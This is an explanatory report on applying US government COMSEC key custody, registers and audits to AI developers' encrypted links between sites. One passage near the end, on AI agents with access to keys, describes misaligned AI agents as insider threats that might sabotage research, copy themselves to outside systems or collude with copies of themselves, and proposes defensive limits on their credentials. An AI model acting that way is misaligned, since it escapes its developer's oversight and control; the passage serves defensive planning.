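# Applying government COMSEC custody and key accounting at private AI developers

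## What a COMSEC account is and why an AI developer would copy one

Communications security, or COMSEC, is the US government's term for the rules and equipment that protect its communications, mainly through encryption. Encryption devices need keys, the secret values that make encrypted data readable again, and much of the daily work of COMSEC is looking after those keys. The government assigns keys and devices to a COMSEC account, a numbered administrative unit inside an agency, a military unit or a contractor, and holds one named person responsible for everything in it.

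AI developers now run networks that need similar care. A developer may train a model in one data centre, test it in another and house its researchers in a third city, with lines between them that cross other people's land and equipment. The developer encrypts these lines, so it has keys to guard. It cannot simply join the government's system, because it cannot grant security clearances and the law does not treat its keys as classified. It can copy the system piece by piece and look for substitutes for the parts it cannot copy.

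### What a stolen key gives away

Each of the developer's sites has a network encryptor at its edge, a device that encrypts all traffic leaving for another site. A matching device at the other site decrypts it, so anyone who taps the fibre in between collects what looks like random data. In the simplest arrangement, both devices hold the same key, typically a random 256-bit number.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service taps the encrypted line and stores what it collects. A year later, an employee sells the service a copy of the key. Without breaking the cipher, the service can now read everything it recorded while that key was in use, and it can keep reading new traffic until the developer changes the key. Nothing looks wrong at the developer's end, because a copied key still works for its owner. Elaine Barker and her colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),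 the US standards agency, compared a key to the combination of a safe in a passage that *NIST Releases SP 800-57, Part 1, Rev. 3* reprints. Even the strongest safe gives no protection, they wrote, once an adversary knows the combination.

Keys are also harder to contain than the things they protect. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, argued that a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities, are practical to defend partly because they are so large. Weights run to terabytes, so the defender has a chance to notice or stop a transfer. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, and an engineer could copy it onto a slip of paper. A cap on outgoing bandwidth may prevent the theft of weights but does nothing to prevent the theft of a key, so the developer has to control the people and devices that come near the key.

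The damage from a stolen key depends on what the key is used for. Many modern encryptors agree on a fresh key for each session, discard it afterward, and use a long-lived key only to prove their identity. A thief who steals the long-lived key cannot read recordings of past sessions, but he can impersonate one of the sites and intercept later ones. If the operator instead loads one secret into both devices and they encrypt directly under it, a thief who steals that secret can read the old recordings too. Automatic key agreement therefore reduces the damage from a theft, but the operator still needs to guard the long-lived key.

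Developers commonly keep their most valuable long-lived keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that creates and uses keys without revealing them. A properly configured HSM leaves no readable key for an employee to copy. But it carries out its administrators' commands, so somebody with the right credentials can order it to use a key for the wrong purpose or to make a backup for a second device. Custody therefore shifts from controlling who holds the key to controlling who holds the credentials. Government contractors are going through the same change. In the talk *COMSEC*, Bilpuch (2021), a COMSEC manager at the defence contractor RTX, asked other contractors whether they still had physical keying material and, if so, why.

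### Five parts that check one another

The government's system for controlling its own keys has five parts: a named custodian, an account, an outside office that keeps its own record, two-person handling, and cleared staff who can be prosecuted for mishandling keys.

The custodian is a person appointed by a proper authority. NIST's glossary entry *COMSEC account manager* gives the official definition of the role, which covers the receipt, transfer, accountability, safeguarding and destruction of all COMSEC material in the account. "COMSEC account manager" is the current term in US rules, and "custodian" is the older, shorter one. The account ties each item to the custodian, so anyone checking can compare what the custodian should have with what is in the safe at any time.

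The central office of record, a government office outside the custodian's organisation, opens the account, supplies its operating procedures, keeps a separate record of what the account holds and audits the account against that record. For the most sensitive keys, the rules also require two-person integrity, which means that nobody may be alone with the key and each of the two people present must be able to spot a wrong step by the other, for example by telling a theft from a routine backup.

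Companies that hold classified information follow the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 117.21 requires the account manager, the alternate manager and the company's facility security officer to hold a final security clearance, a government decision after investigation that a person may have access to classified information. The clearance must be Top Secret for account managers who can access operational Top Secret keys. Every employee who needs classified COMSEC information first gets a briefing, which includes the penalties for disclosure under sections 793, 794 and 798 of the federal criminal code. Those who need classified cryptographic information must also be US citizens and sign a certificate of access, and some agencies may require them to accept the possibility of a polygraph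 examination.

Each of these parts is weak alone, as the example of a custodian who decides to sell a key shows. If he takes the key and strikes it from the account's books, which he controls, the next audit will find the difference because the central office's record still lists the key. If he instead copies the key and puts the original back, both records will match the contents of the safe, and no audit will find a discrepancy. The safeguard against copying is the second person in the room.

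The second person helps only if she would object to misuse. The government therefore investigates both people before giving either access to the key, and both know the legal penalties for misusing it. An investigation judges character at one point in time, and some of these judgements are wrong. When they are, the two-person rule and the outside record limit what an untrustworthy person can do alone. A named custodian matters most after something has gone wrong, because auditors know whom to question about a missing item and an employee who finds a misplaced key knows whom to call.

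Two cleared people who agree to copy a key together can get past most of these controls. The system makes such collusion unlikely and punishes it severely, but it has no third observer to detect it. The five parts also depend on one another, so a company that copies only some of them gets less than a proportional share of the security. If it takes only the easy steps of appointing a custodian and starting a key register, it has a record that no outsider checks and a custodian whom nobody has investigated. That would catch honest mistakes, but probably not someone who copies the key and puts the original back.

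### Who may open an account

The rules do not allow for a developer to ask the government for a COMSEC account and put its network keys into it, though that would be the simplest course. Section 117.21 applies to a contractor that needs COMSEC systems to perform a contract, that installs, maintains or operates COMSEC equipment for the government, or that researches, develops or produces such systems and equipment.

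When a contract involves COMSEC material accountable to a central office of record, the contracting officer tells the company that it must have an account. The company then chooses employees who are US citizens to serve as account manager and alternate, and sends their names to its cognizant security agency, one of five bodies that supervise industrial security, including the Departments of Defense and Energy. That agency forwards the names and the contractual requirement to the central office of record, and confirms that the employees have their clearances and briefings. The central office opens the account only after this confirmation. The company must also have a government determination that it is eligible for access to classified information, and the regulation uses the word "contractor" only for entities that have one.

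A developer that wants an account for its own training network cannot get past the first step of this procedure. It has no contracting officer to declare the need, no accountable material, and no government office with a reason to keep a second record of its keys. Even a company that sends the government an unsolicited proposal for a COMSEC system of its own design gets a review, not an account. The agency that receives the proposal forwards it to an official at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and code-making agency.

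A classified contract for other work can be useful to a developer, but it apparently would not extend government COMSEC rules to the company's own keys. The Code of Federal Regulations defines COMSEC by reference to government telecommunications relating to national security. The "CRYPTO" marking, which identifies the most closely guarded keys, is for unencrypted keying material that protects classified or sensitive information that is the government's or derived from it. The keys to a line that carries only the company's own research fit neither definition. On this reading, a developer could run an exemplary COMSEC account for a defence project and still guard the keys to its most valuable models however it liked.

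Civilian guidance exists for those other keys. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), the latest draft of NIST's general guide, covers keys from creation through backup and recovery to destruction. The guide is free for private organisations to use, but it does not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve. A developer can learn from it how to handle keys properly, but gets no outside office, audit or cleared staff, since its use is voluntary and nobody checks.

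*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of the leading AI laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. The government has moved some way towards this. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help in vetting staff. These partnerships are voluntary, so for now each developer decides for itself how well to guard its keys.

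### The private standard so far

The SL5 Task Force has made the most detailed public attempt at a private equivalent of government protection. Its name refers to Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of five security levels for AI developers that RAND described after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and insider-threat work. RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo that builds on the RAND work, calls for a national effort to reach that level.

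Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the taskforce as a project inside a US nonprofit, with participants from AI laboratories, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and the national security world. Version 0.1 of its draft standard is dated March 2026 and appeared as a preprint in May. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an adversary comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion and can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. Bribing or coercing a single key custodian would be a small expense for such an adversary. The best reason for a developer to consider COMSEC is that the government developed it to withstand opponents of this kind, unlike ordinary corporate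 practice.

The network in the draft is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network, but it may span several sites, such as data centres and a research office in San Francisco. Encrypted lines join the sites, and the developer places at least two network encryptors from different suppliers in series on each line, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Each encryptor must contain cryptographic modules validated to Level 3 or higher of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for such modules. The systems that work directly with the most sensitive models sit in Weight Enclaves, isolated zones that each stay within one facility. Enclaves at different sites have no direct network connection to each other. Any transfer too large for an enclave's outbound bandwidth limit, such as a full set of weights, must travel on encrypted physical media.

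So the lines between sites would carry mostly research code, experiments and model outputs. These are also worth stealing. Thiergart and colleagues count them among the critical assets, and an adversary could, for example, train an imitation of a model on its outputs.

Buying the two encryptors from different suppliers protects the developer against a bad product, but custody of the keys needs separate attention. An employee who holds the keys to both devices can open both layers, so the second encryptor adds no protection against him. The standard also expresses doubt that long-distance lines can withstand a state adversary at all, even with several validated encryptors in series, and lists this as an open question. If they can't, more of the traffic would have to move on physical media. Those media also need keys and someone at each end to hold them, so the custody problem would remain.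 Holding those keys is close to the traditional work of a COMSEC custodian.

Thiergart and colleagues often adapt government rules by substitution. They take the rules for buildings that hold the most sensitive intelligence, replace "classified information" with "SL5-protected information", and let the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the building. They also replace clearances with the Task Force's private scale of Sensitivity Levels. The method is sensible, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The same doubt applies to keys, because a company that writes itself a rule as strict as the NSA's also decides whether it has complied.

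The draft covers keys only briefly. It calls for dual authorisation, the approval of two people, especially for operations involving the most sensitive models or the keys protecting them, but it has no control on custody of the keys to the lines between sites. This may be because version 0.1 deals only with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves much else to later versions and existing standards. A developer that followed the draft exactly would have two good encryptors at each end of every line but would still have to work out who should hold their keys.

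## Listing the keys and naming the custodians

A developer that wants to copy COMSEC first has to decide which of its keys need a custodian. Government custodians rarely face this choice, because the office that issues a key also marks it. The Department of Defense's *COMSEC Supplement to Industrial Security Manual for Safeguarding Classified Information* (1988), a set of rules for private contractors, describes the CRYPTO marking as a way to distinguish these keys from other material, so that they go only to people whose duties require them. A private developer's keys carry no such marking, and there are far more of them, because every laptop, web connection and cloud service creates its own. A custodian who had to sign for them all would soon stop checking them.

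A workable test for whether a key belongs on the list is what someone could read or forge with it, and for how long. This rules out many keys, such as a session key that an encryptor erases after an hour, which would give a thief only an hour of traffic. The keys in the table below would give a thief much more. A certificate authority, in the third row, vouches for devices by signing a certificate for each one with its root key. An HSM's master key encrypts the other keys that the HSM stores or backs up.

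| Key | What a thief could read | What a thief could forge | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryptor device key | Nothing already recorded, if a different key encrypts the traffic | The identity of one encryptor | Until other devices stop accepting it |
| Key shared by two encryptors | Everything those two devices encrypted under it | Traffic that the far end accepts as genuine | New traffic until the key changes, old recordings for good |
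| Certificate-authority root key | Nothing directly | The identity of any device that relies on that authority | Until every device drops the root, often years |
| HSM master key | The keys stored or backed up under it, and the data they protect | Anything those keys can sign | As long as a backup survives |
| Code-signing key | Nothing directly | Software that protected machines will run | Until every machine rejects the key |

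The time column matters as much as the others because, for example, changing a code-signing key achieves little until every machine stops accepting the old one.

Code-signing keys belong on the list, although they have little to do with the lines between sites. Thiergart and colleagues would let the AI chips in a Weight Enclave run only signed code, so anyone with the signing key could get their own program running next to the weights. For signing, they cite SC-12, NIST's key management control, but their draft has no SC-12 entry yet, so a developer has to decide for itself who should hold the key. So do the keys to encrypted media belong on the list, because a thief with both a disk and its key could have a full set of weights, which stays valuable for as long as the model does.

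Some keys pass the test even though the developer does not control them. Under the same draft, the AI chips accept firmware (their built-in software) only if the manufacturer has signed it, and the manufacturer keeps the signing key. The developer can list that key and the manufacturer's name but cannot appoint a custodian for it.

A private developer's list also needs a yearly review to remove keys no longer in use, because an old link key can still decrypt old recordings. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017), which Marine Corps and Coast Guard accounts also follow, requires custodians to review every year whether the unit still needs everything it holds.

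### A three-site network with 20 keys

Suppose a developer has a training site, a testing site and a research office, with three links, one between each pair. Following the SL5 draft, the developer puts two encryptors from different suppliers in series at each end of each link, which makes four per link and 12 in all. The encryptors next to the outside line form the outer layer, and those behind them form the inner layer.

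Each encryptor has its own device key, which proves its identity. It also shares a link key with the encryptor at the other end, and the two use that key to encrypt traffic. Each layer has its own certificate authority, so no single root key can certify devices in both layers.

| Key | Distinct keys | Copies of each | Installed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device keys | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Shared link keys | 6 | 2 | 12 |
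| Root keys | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | | 26 |

Backups would add more copies. The example leaves out HSM master keys and code-signing keys because their number depends on how a developer has built its systems.

Each new link adds six distinct keys and eight installed copies. If the developer opens two more sites and links every pair of sites, it will have ten links, 62 keys and 82 installed copies. That is still far fewer keys than its ordinary office network uses, and a few people could keep track of them.

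One person with the keys to both layers would cancel the benefit of the second encryptor, so the developer should also divide custody, with one set of custodians for the ten outer keys and another for the ten inner keys. An adversary who bribes one custodian then cannot read any recorded traffic.

### What the government asks of a custodian

The Navy's manuals and the 1988 contractor rules describe the custodian's job in far more detail than the federal regulations do.

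In the Navy, the commanding officer signs a letter appointing each custodian and alternate, and a new commander has 60 days to sign new ones. Defense Department inspectors also check for the letter. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), which reproduces the June 2026 checklist, lists a missing letter as a low-severity finding. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Training* (2026) lists missing proof of training as a medium-severity one. The higher rating for training makes sense, since a letter is of little use if the custodian does not know the job.

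The 1988 rules called for contractors to choose custodians of exemplary loyalty, reliability and honesty who had never lost such a post through negligence. Custodians had to do the work themselves every day, because the Department did not want managers holding the title merely to keep control of the account. The Naval Communications Security Material System's *COMSEC Management for Commanding Officers Handbook* (2015) advises commanders to put aptitude, attention to detail and experience ahead of rank. Learning the routine takes several months, so the handbook recommends that people who have never managed keys start as alternates.

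Navy custodians normally complete formal training before they are appointed. If the course is full, a new custodian works through practical qualifications before appointment instead and has 90 days to finish the course, while an alternate has 180. Under the Defense Department checklist, custodians have six months.

NIST's glossary describes an *alternate COMSEC account manager* as someone who does the custodian's job during a temporary authorised absence, but the U.S. Navy makes alternates equally responsible for the account at all times. The custodian may be absent for up to 60 days, after which the unit has to appoint a new custodian.

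When a new custodian takes over, the old and new custodians together look at every item in the account and sign an inventory, which goes to the central office. The change takes effect on the day they sign. Under the Department of Defense rules for contractors, the old custodian remains responsible for any unexplained discrepancy until the central office clears it, so the company should schedule the change at least 40 days before he leaves. If he leaves suddenly, his successor and a cleared witness immediately count everything, and if his absence is unauthorised, the company reports it to the central office.

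Custodians should also be independent of the people who use the keys. A Navy custodian issues keys to users only after checking that each is authorised to hold them, and users sign for what they receive. The separation is incomplete, however, because the custodian normally reports to the communications officer, who depends on the keys to keep the network running. The Navy therefore gives the custodian direct access to the commanding officer, who must also carry out or order spot checks every quarter.

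### What a company can adopt by its own decision

A chief executive can do most of this without anyone's permission, including signing appointment letters, naming alternates, setting a training deadline and a 60-day limit on absences, and requiring an inventory whenever a custodian changes. The company would have to write its own course, but with 20 keys and two models of encryptor, it would have much less to teach than the Navy does.

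In a handover inventory, a Navy custodian can check a paper key or a device in a safe by sight, but this doesn't work for a key stored inside an encryptor. The company's two custodians would instead compare each key's fingerprint, a short value computed from the key that identifies it without revealing it, with the entry in the key register. An inventory can't show whether a key has been copied, so the company should also replace every key the departing custodian could have read. If the outer-layer custodian leaves, the company would replace at most three link keys and six device keys, and cancel his credentials for the HSM that holds the outer root key.

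The central office confirms the custodian of a government account, but a company choosing its own custodian has no such outside check. Under the 1988 rules, custodians of accounts that held only unclassified keys needed no clearance, although they had to be US citizens whom the contractor judged trustworthy. The central office still opened those accounts and confirmed the appointments, which suggests that an outside check can work even without clearances. The precedent is of limited help to a private developer, because those keys protected less sensitive traffic than the government's classified lines, and the adversary in the SL5 draft could easily afford a bribe. A developer therefore needs some substitute for the clearance investigation as well as for the central office.

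### Whether a network administrator may hold the keys

In a young company, the best candidate for custodian is often the engineer who installed the encryptors. The government permits a similar overlap between running a system and holding its keys. The Naval Communications Security Material System allows a custodian with the right training to also administer the computer that manages the account's keys, but national policy bars that person from also serving as the security officer who reviews the computer's audit data.

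Keeping the link keys from the administrator forces him to steal data in the way the developer is most likely to detect. He works inside the site and could copy data before it reaches the encryptors, but he would then have to get a large amount of it out of a closed network without anyone noticing. If he had the keys, he could carry out only those, which are tiny, and leave an accomplice to record the traffic outside.

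A large developer can completely separate the jobs of running the encryptors and holding the keys. A small one may have to combine them, which is less dangerous with two layers of encryption. One engineer can run the outer encryptors and hold the outer keys, provided that someone else does both for the inner layer and neither can change the other's devices. If the same administrator runs both layers, he should hold no keys. In every case, a third person should read the logs.

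### Who can overrule the custodian

Custodians should not report to anyone whose bonus depends on finishing a training run. The 1988 rules made a contractor's custodian answer to the facility security officer for COMSEC duties, and a developer could similarly have its custodians report to the chief security officer. They should also have a written right to go straight to the chief executive. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, the senior manager of a cleared contractor's facility may not delegate accountability for the facility to a subordinate, and a developer can adopt the same principle. The Navy's manual names the active involvement of commanders as the single common factor in preventing major COMSEC failures, though it gives no figures to support this.

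Suppose the link key between the training and testing sites expires at midnight on Friday, and the only custodian on duty is ill. A training run is waiting for code from the other site, and the head of research wants to keep using the old key over the weekend.

In a similar case, a Navy commanding officer may extend a key's period of use by up to two hours to finish a transmission without reporting it. A longer extension needs approval from the controlling authority, the command that manages the keys for the whole network. A commander may also waive the required length of government service for a custodian, but every other waiver of the appointment rules needs approval from a higher office, lasts at most a year and does not renew automatically.

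A developer could adopt the two-hour limit unchanged. It should also record every extension, which the Navy does not require, because repeated "exceptional" delays would be an early sign that the rule had stopped working. Someone who does not need the run to finish should approve anything longer. That independence is hard to copy at an AI company, where almost everyone gains when a model ships. A board member or an outside security firm on call would be closer to a controlling authority than the chief security officer, who reports to the same chief executive as the head of research.

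It also helps to treat delaying a key change differently from giving someone access to the key. Using a key for two more hours slightly increases what a thief could read, but handing it to an engineer so that he can fix the link himself may compromise it permanently. No executive should have the power to order that, or to block a report of a suspected theft. The Navy handbook requires a report even if the custodian or his supervisor doubts that an incident happened. Custodians will face pressure less often if they load the next key in advance, which many encryptors allow, because one person's illness then won't stop a link.

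### How many custodians a growing company needs

The Navy requires at least a custodian and one alternate. For accounts that may hold Top Secret keys, it strongly recommends two more alternates, because the safe has two combinations, no custodian may know both, and it takes four people for two to know each one. Under the 1988 contractor rules, however, companies could normally have no more than two alternates and were asked to keep the number to an absolute minimum, presumably because each additional person with access gives an adversary someone else to approach.

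In the three-site example, four people are enough for the central work, with a custodian and an alternate for each layer, but the company should also plan for turnover. If each person stays two years on average, two will leave every year. If a successor takes six months to learn the job, one person will on average be in training at any time, so the company needs about five people to fill four posts. A start-up that waits for a resignation before looking for a successor will have an untrained custodian for months.

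Someone also has to load keys at each site. The Navy gives this work to "local elements", groups of users who sign for keys from the account and are responsible for them but don't run an account of their own. Two such people at each site would make six in the example and ten at a company with five sites. The larger company would have 62 keys instead of 20, but the same four central custodians could probably still manage them. Travel and covering for one another would become difficult first.

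Having one trusted person cover both layers would save a salary but undo the division between them. The Code of Federal Regulations restricts a similar arrangement, allowing one person to manage several accounts only if each central office concerned approves.

### AI agents with access to keys

A developer that automates its own research will have AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, running parts of its infrastructure, and some may hold credentials to the systems that manage keys. The custodian rules were not written for agents, which have no career to lose and will not be deterred by a briefing on the espionage laws. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider threat that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. They expect defences against foreign states to cover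 much of this risk, and they leave measures specific to misaligned AI to later versions of their draft. Until those measures exist, a developer can list every agent's credential under the name of a human custodian and apply the usual test of what the agent could read or forge with it, and for how long. An agent could safely monitor expiry dates and prepare a key change for a custodian to approve, but it should not be able to export a key, make a backup or approve its own request. A second agent should not serve as the alternate custodian, because two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake and, if the model is misaligned, may pursue the same aims.

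## Recording, counting and auditing keys

A custodian is responsible for a key, but somebody else has to be able to check the custodian's account of it. The government opens a record for each accountable key when it produces the key, closes the record when two people have destroyed the key, and keeps a second copy of the record in an office that the custodian does not control. A developer can copy most of this easily because encryptors and HSMs already write logs, but finding someone to keep the second copy is hard.

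### One paper key from production to destruction

When the NSA produces a key on paper, it gives the key a three-part name, such as USKAT D 2333, edition BC, serial 18 (an example from the U.S. Navy's manual). The short title (USKAT D 2333) identifies the series, the edition identifies the batch that replaces the previous one, and the serial number identifies a single copy.

The producing agency also assigns an accounting code, which determines who tracks the key and how closely. The U.S. Army's *Techniques for Communications Security* (2020) lists five codes.

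| Code | Form of the key | Who tracks it until destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical | Central office, by serial number |
| 2 | Physical | Central office, by quantity |
| 4 | Physical | The account alone |
| 6 | Electronic | Central office |
| 7 | Electronic | The account alone |

Some unclassified items carry code 1 because the code does not depend on classification. The code governs how people count an item, while classification governs how they store and handle it.

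When the key leaves for a unit, the sender files a transfer report and the central office lists the key as in transit. The receiving custodian checks the package for tampering, compares its contents with the enclosed form and reports receipt. Every month the central office sends each account a list of shipments that no one has reported receiving, so a key lost on the way leaves an open entry.

The custodian then issues the key to users, who sign a hand receipt, but the custodian still has to account for it to the central office. The Navy treats a missing hand receipt as a security incident. If the person who signed will be away for more than 30 days, the key normally goes back to the custodian, who reissues it to someone else.

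Twice a year, the custodian counts everything under codes 1, 2 and 6 and sends the result to the central office. Army custodians count items under codes 4 and 7 once a year and whenever the custodian changes.

Once a key's period of use ends, the people holding it normally have 12 hours to destroy it. Two cleared people stay for the whole process and sign a report. The deadline can be extended for practical reasons, such as a long holiday weekend, and a custodian has until the fifth day of the next month to destroy copies he never issued. The central office takes the key off the account's list when it receives the report.

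### How the outside record exposes a false entry

The central office's computer compares each inventory with its own record and returns a list of differences. An item is "short" if the central office still lists it and the account does not. It is "excess" if the account holds it but the central office has not charged it to the account. Most explanations the U.S. Navy suggests are clerical, such as a destruction report that nobody sent. An account has 90 days to clear up the differences.

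If a custodian steals a code 1 key and deletes it from his own records, the next inventory shows the key as missing, because the central office learned of the key from the sender and the custodian cannot edit that office's record. An outside office that only copied the custodian's records every six months would miss the theft, because it would copy the deletion too.

A cleverer thief would file a false destruction report, so that the central office closed its entry and the two records agreed. To do this, he would have to forge the witness's signature or recruit the witness. The outside record therefore doesn't stop theft by itself, but it prevents the thief from deleting a record unnoticed. He has to file a dated false statement with a second person's name on it, and an auditor can later question that person.

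Auditors visit Army and Navy accounts every 24 months. The Army's auditors count all the accountable material and examine the records and physical security. They usually announce a visit about 45 days ahead but may also come without warning. Advance notice gives custodians time to prepare, but it could also let a dishonest one hide problems. A Navy auditor must watch one audit and conduct two under supervision before qualifying. Under the Defense Department checklist on STIG Viewer, reviewers also look for past inspection reports and confirm that the site is correcting the faults.

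### A control with a blank in it

The SL5 draft does not contain a private version of these rules, since version 0.1 has no entry for SC-12, NIST's key management control. Thiergart and colleagues present the draft as a partial overlay, an incomplete set of additions to existing NIST controls. The complete version will build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold Secret information, which incorporates other federal baselines.

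The underlying NIST control requires an organisation to manage its keys according to requirements that it sets itself, according to the text in STIGViewer's *Cryptographic Key Establishment and Management*. The control applies to low-, moderate- and high-impact systems alike. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *SC-12 Cryptographic Key Establishment and Management* assigns responsibility to the owner of the information resource or someone the owner designates. That may suit a university, but at an AI developer the owner of the network could be the person whom the record is supposed to check.

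The Defense Department's checklist cites SC-12 alongside the NSA's COMSEC policy manual, so a military account has detailed rules for applying the control. A developer has to write its own rules, and it may as well fill in the blank in SC-12 with the government's steps.

### A register that machines fill in

The developer's equivalent of the account record is a key register with one entry for every key and every copy. For keys inside equipment, most entries should come directly from the equipment's logs, because a custodian who enters them by hand could falsify them.

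| Government step | Entry in the key register | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Name and serial number | Key's fingerprint, edition and the encryptor that will hold each copy | HSM log |
| Accounting code | Whether an outside reviewer tracks every copy | Written policy |
| Transfer report | HSM encrypts a copy for a particular encryptor | HSM log |
| Receipt | That encryptor loads the copy | Encryptor log |
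| Hand receipt | Person at the site responsible for the encryptor | Signature |
| Inventory | Fingerprints of all keys now in each encryptor | Direct query to the encryptor |
| Destruction report | Encryptor erases the copy | Encryptor log, or two witnesses if it keeps none |

The last row follows government practice. A U.S. Navy custodian may destroy an electronic key in the account's computer without a witness, because the software records what he did. The same applies to handheld devices that carry keys to the encryptors, provided they keep an audit trail that someone reviews. If a device keeps no audit trail, two people must watch the erasure. A developer should therefore ask before buying an encryptor whether it logs erasures and can list the fingerprints of the keys it holds. Without those two features, the register depends on what people report.

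The logs also need protection from the custodians. Each device should number its entries in sequence, as the Navy's software numbers its transactions, so that a jump from entry 118 to 120 shows that one is missing. The devices should send their entries to a machine that the custodians cannot alter. That machine can add a digest to each entry, a short value computed from the entry and the previous digest. Changing an old entry would change every digest after it, and a reviewer who had written down the latest digest would notice.

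Backups need their own entry in the register because restoring one can bring back destroyed keys. The Navy's manual warns that when an account restores its computer from a backup tape, every key destroyed since the last backup reappears, and the custodian has to destroy it again. Restoring an HSM from a backup can have the same effect. The register should show what each backup contains and when somebody last restored one. It should also record any suspected compromise and when the replacement key came into use.

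The register contains no keys, but it is still sensitive. The Navy classifies any report that shows when a classified key takes effect as at least Confidential. A spy who obtained the developer's register would learn which encryptor protects which line and when its key changes, which would help the spy decide whom to bribe and when.

### One month on the three-site network

In the three-site example, 12 encryptors hold 12 copies of six link keys. Suppose the developer replaces all six keys on the first of each month and has one HSM for each layer of encryption. On 1 November, each HSM generates three new keys. It encrypts a copy of each key for each of the two encryptors on its link and keeps no copy. The encryptors load the new keys, switch to them and erase the October keys.

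An error-free changeover produces 42 log entries: six for generating keys, 12 for encrypting copies, 12 for loads and 12 for erasures. This time one erasure is missing. The custodian of the inner layer assumes everything worked and marks all his October copies as destroyed. The reviewer, who works from the device logs, counts one fewer.

| | October keys | November keys |
|---|---|---|
| Copies installed before the change | 12 | 0 |
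| Loads in the logs | 0 | 12 |
| Erasures in the logs | 11 | 0 |
| Copies left by the reviewer's count | 1 | 12 |
| Copies left by the custodians' count | 0 | 12 |

The reviewer counts 13 live copies and the custodians count 12. In the government's terms, the custodians' account is short by one item. The reviewer then matches entries by fingerprint and device, and finds that the extra copy is the October key for the inner layer of the link between the testing site and the research office. The encryptor at the research office never reported erasing it.

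There are three likely explanations. The encryptor may have erased the key but the log message was lost, in which case the sequence numbers will have a gap. The erasure may have failed, in which case a query to the encryptor will show the old key's fingerprint. Or a technician may have swapped the encryptor for a spare during the change, leaving the original in a cupboard or on its way to the manufacturer with the October key still in it. The reviewer can check for a swap by comparing the serial number of the device in the rack with the one in the register.

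The last case would be the most serious, although the layered encryption limits the damage. Someone who extracted the key could remove the inner layer from October's recorded traffic on that link, but would first need the outer key to remove the outer layer.

The reviewer has to match individual entries, because totals can hide errors. If another encryptor had reported its erasure twice, the logs would contain the expected 12 erasures. Code 1 accounting avoids this problem because it counts keys by serial number, whereas code 2 counts only by quantity. A developer with so few keys has no reason to use code 2. A year of monthly changes would produce only 504 entries, which one person could check by hand in a few days.

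The developer also has no reason to take the 90 days the Navy allows for resolving a difference. It could run the comparison 12 hours after each change and require an explanation of any difference by the end of the next day.

### A copied key leaves nothing missing

Reconciliation accounts for every recorded copy of a key but, like any inventory, cannot rule out unrecorded ones. If a thief copies an electronic key, the register's entries for fingerprints, loads and erasures all remain correct, so reconciliation does not reveal the theft.

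Paper keys have some protection against copying because the NSA packs many of them in sealed canisters, and a thief would have to open the canister to photograph an unused key. For an electronic key, the surrounding hardware serves as the seal. The U.S. Army applies this reasoning to its own accounts, where a key needs no additional accounting once it has been decrypted inside a machine from which nobody can extract it unencrypted, but a key decrypted anywhere else does.

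The developer's register is therefore only as reliable as the guarantee that keys never leave hardware unencrypted. An HSM administrator could comply with that rule and still steal a link key by loading an encryption key of his own, ordering the device to export the link key encrypted under it, and decrypting it at home. The developer should set the HSM to encrypt link keys only for the 12 known encryptors and record every change to that setting in the register.

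Some copying leaves traces that accounting can find. If the HSMs encrypted 13 copies in November and the encryptors loaded 12, one copy is unaccounted for. Auditors should also investigate unexpected backups, firmware changes and new administrator accounts. These checks won't catch someone who uses a flaw in the device to read a key without a logged command.

For keys that sign things, the developer can count the signatures as well as the copies of the key. Every certificate signed by a root key should match an approved request, and every signature from the code-signing key should match an approved release. A signature forged with a stolen key will not be on the list of approved requests or releases, so a machine that checks the list can refuse it. This does not work for link keys, because a thief who decrypts recorded traffic produces nothing to count. The best defence there is to change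 the keys often. If they change monthly, a single theft exposes one layer of one link's traffic for a month.

### Two companies that lost track

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, kept its signing keys in HSMs and still lost control of them. An intruder broke into its network in June 2011 and in July began using the company's systems to sign fraudulent certificates. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, eventually counted 531. One let its holder impersonate Google's websites, and somebody used it to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

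DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and revoked the fraudulent certificates it could find, but it missed the Google certificate. The intruder had tampered with logs on the certificate servers, and the company had no complete list elsewhere of what it had signed. The Google certificate was discovered in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which carried its own list of the keys Google's sites should use. Investigators also found serial numbers for which DigiNotar had no matching certificate. Browser makers stopped trusting its certificates within days, and the company was bankrupt before the end of September.

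The intruder used DigiNotar's keys inside the company's HSMs and did not need to copy them, so an inventory would have found every key in its place. A record of signatures, kept on a machine the intruder couldn't reach, would have shown the company which certificates to revoke.

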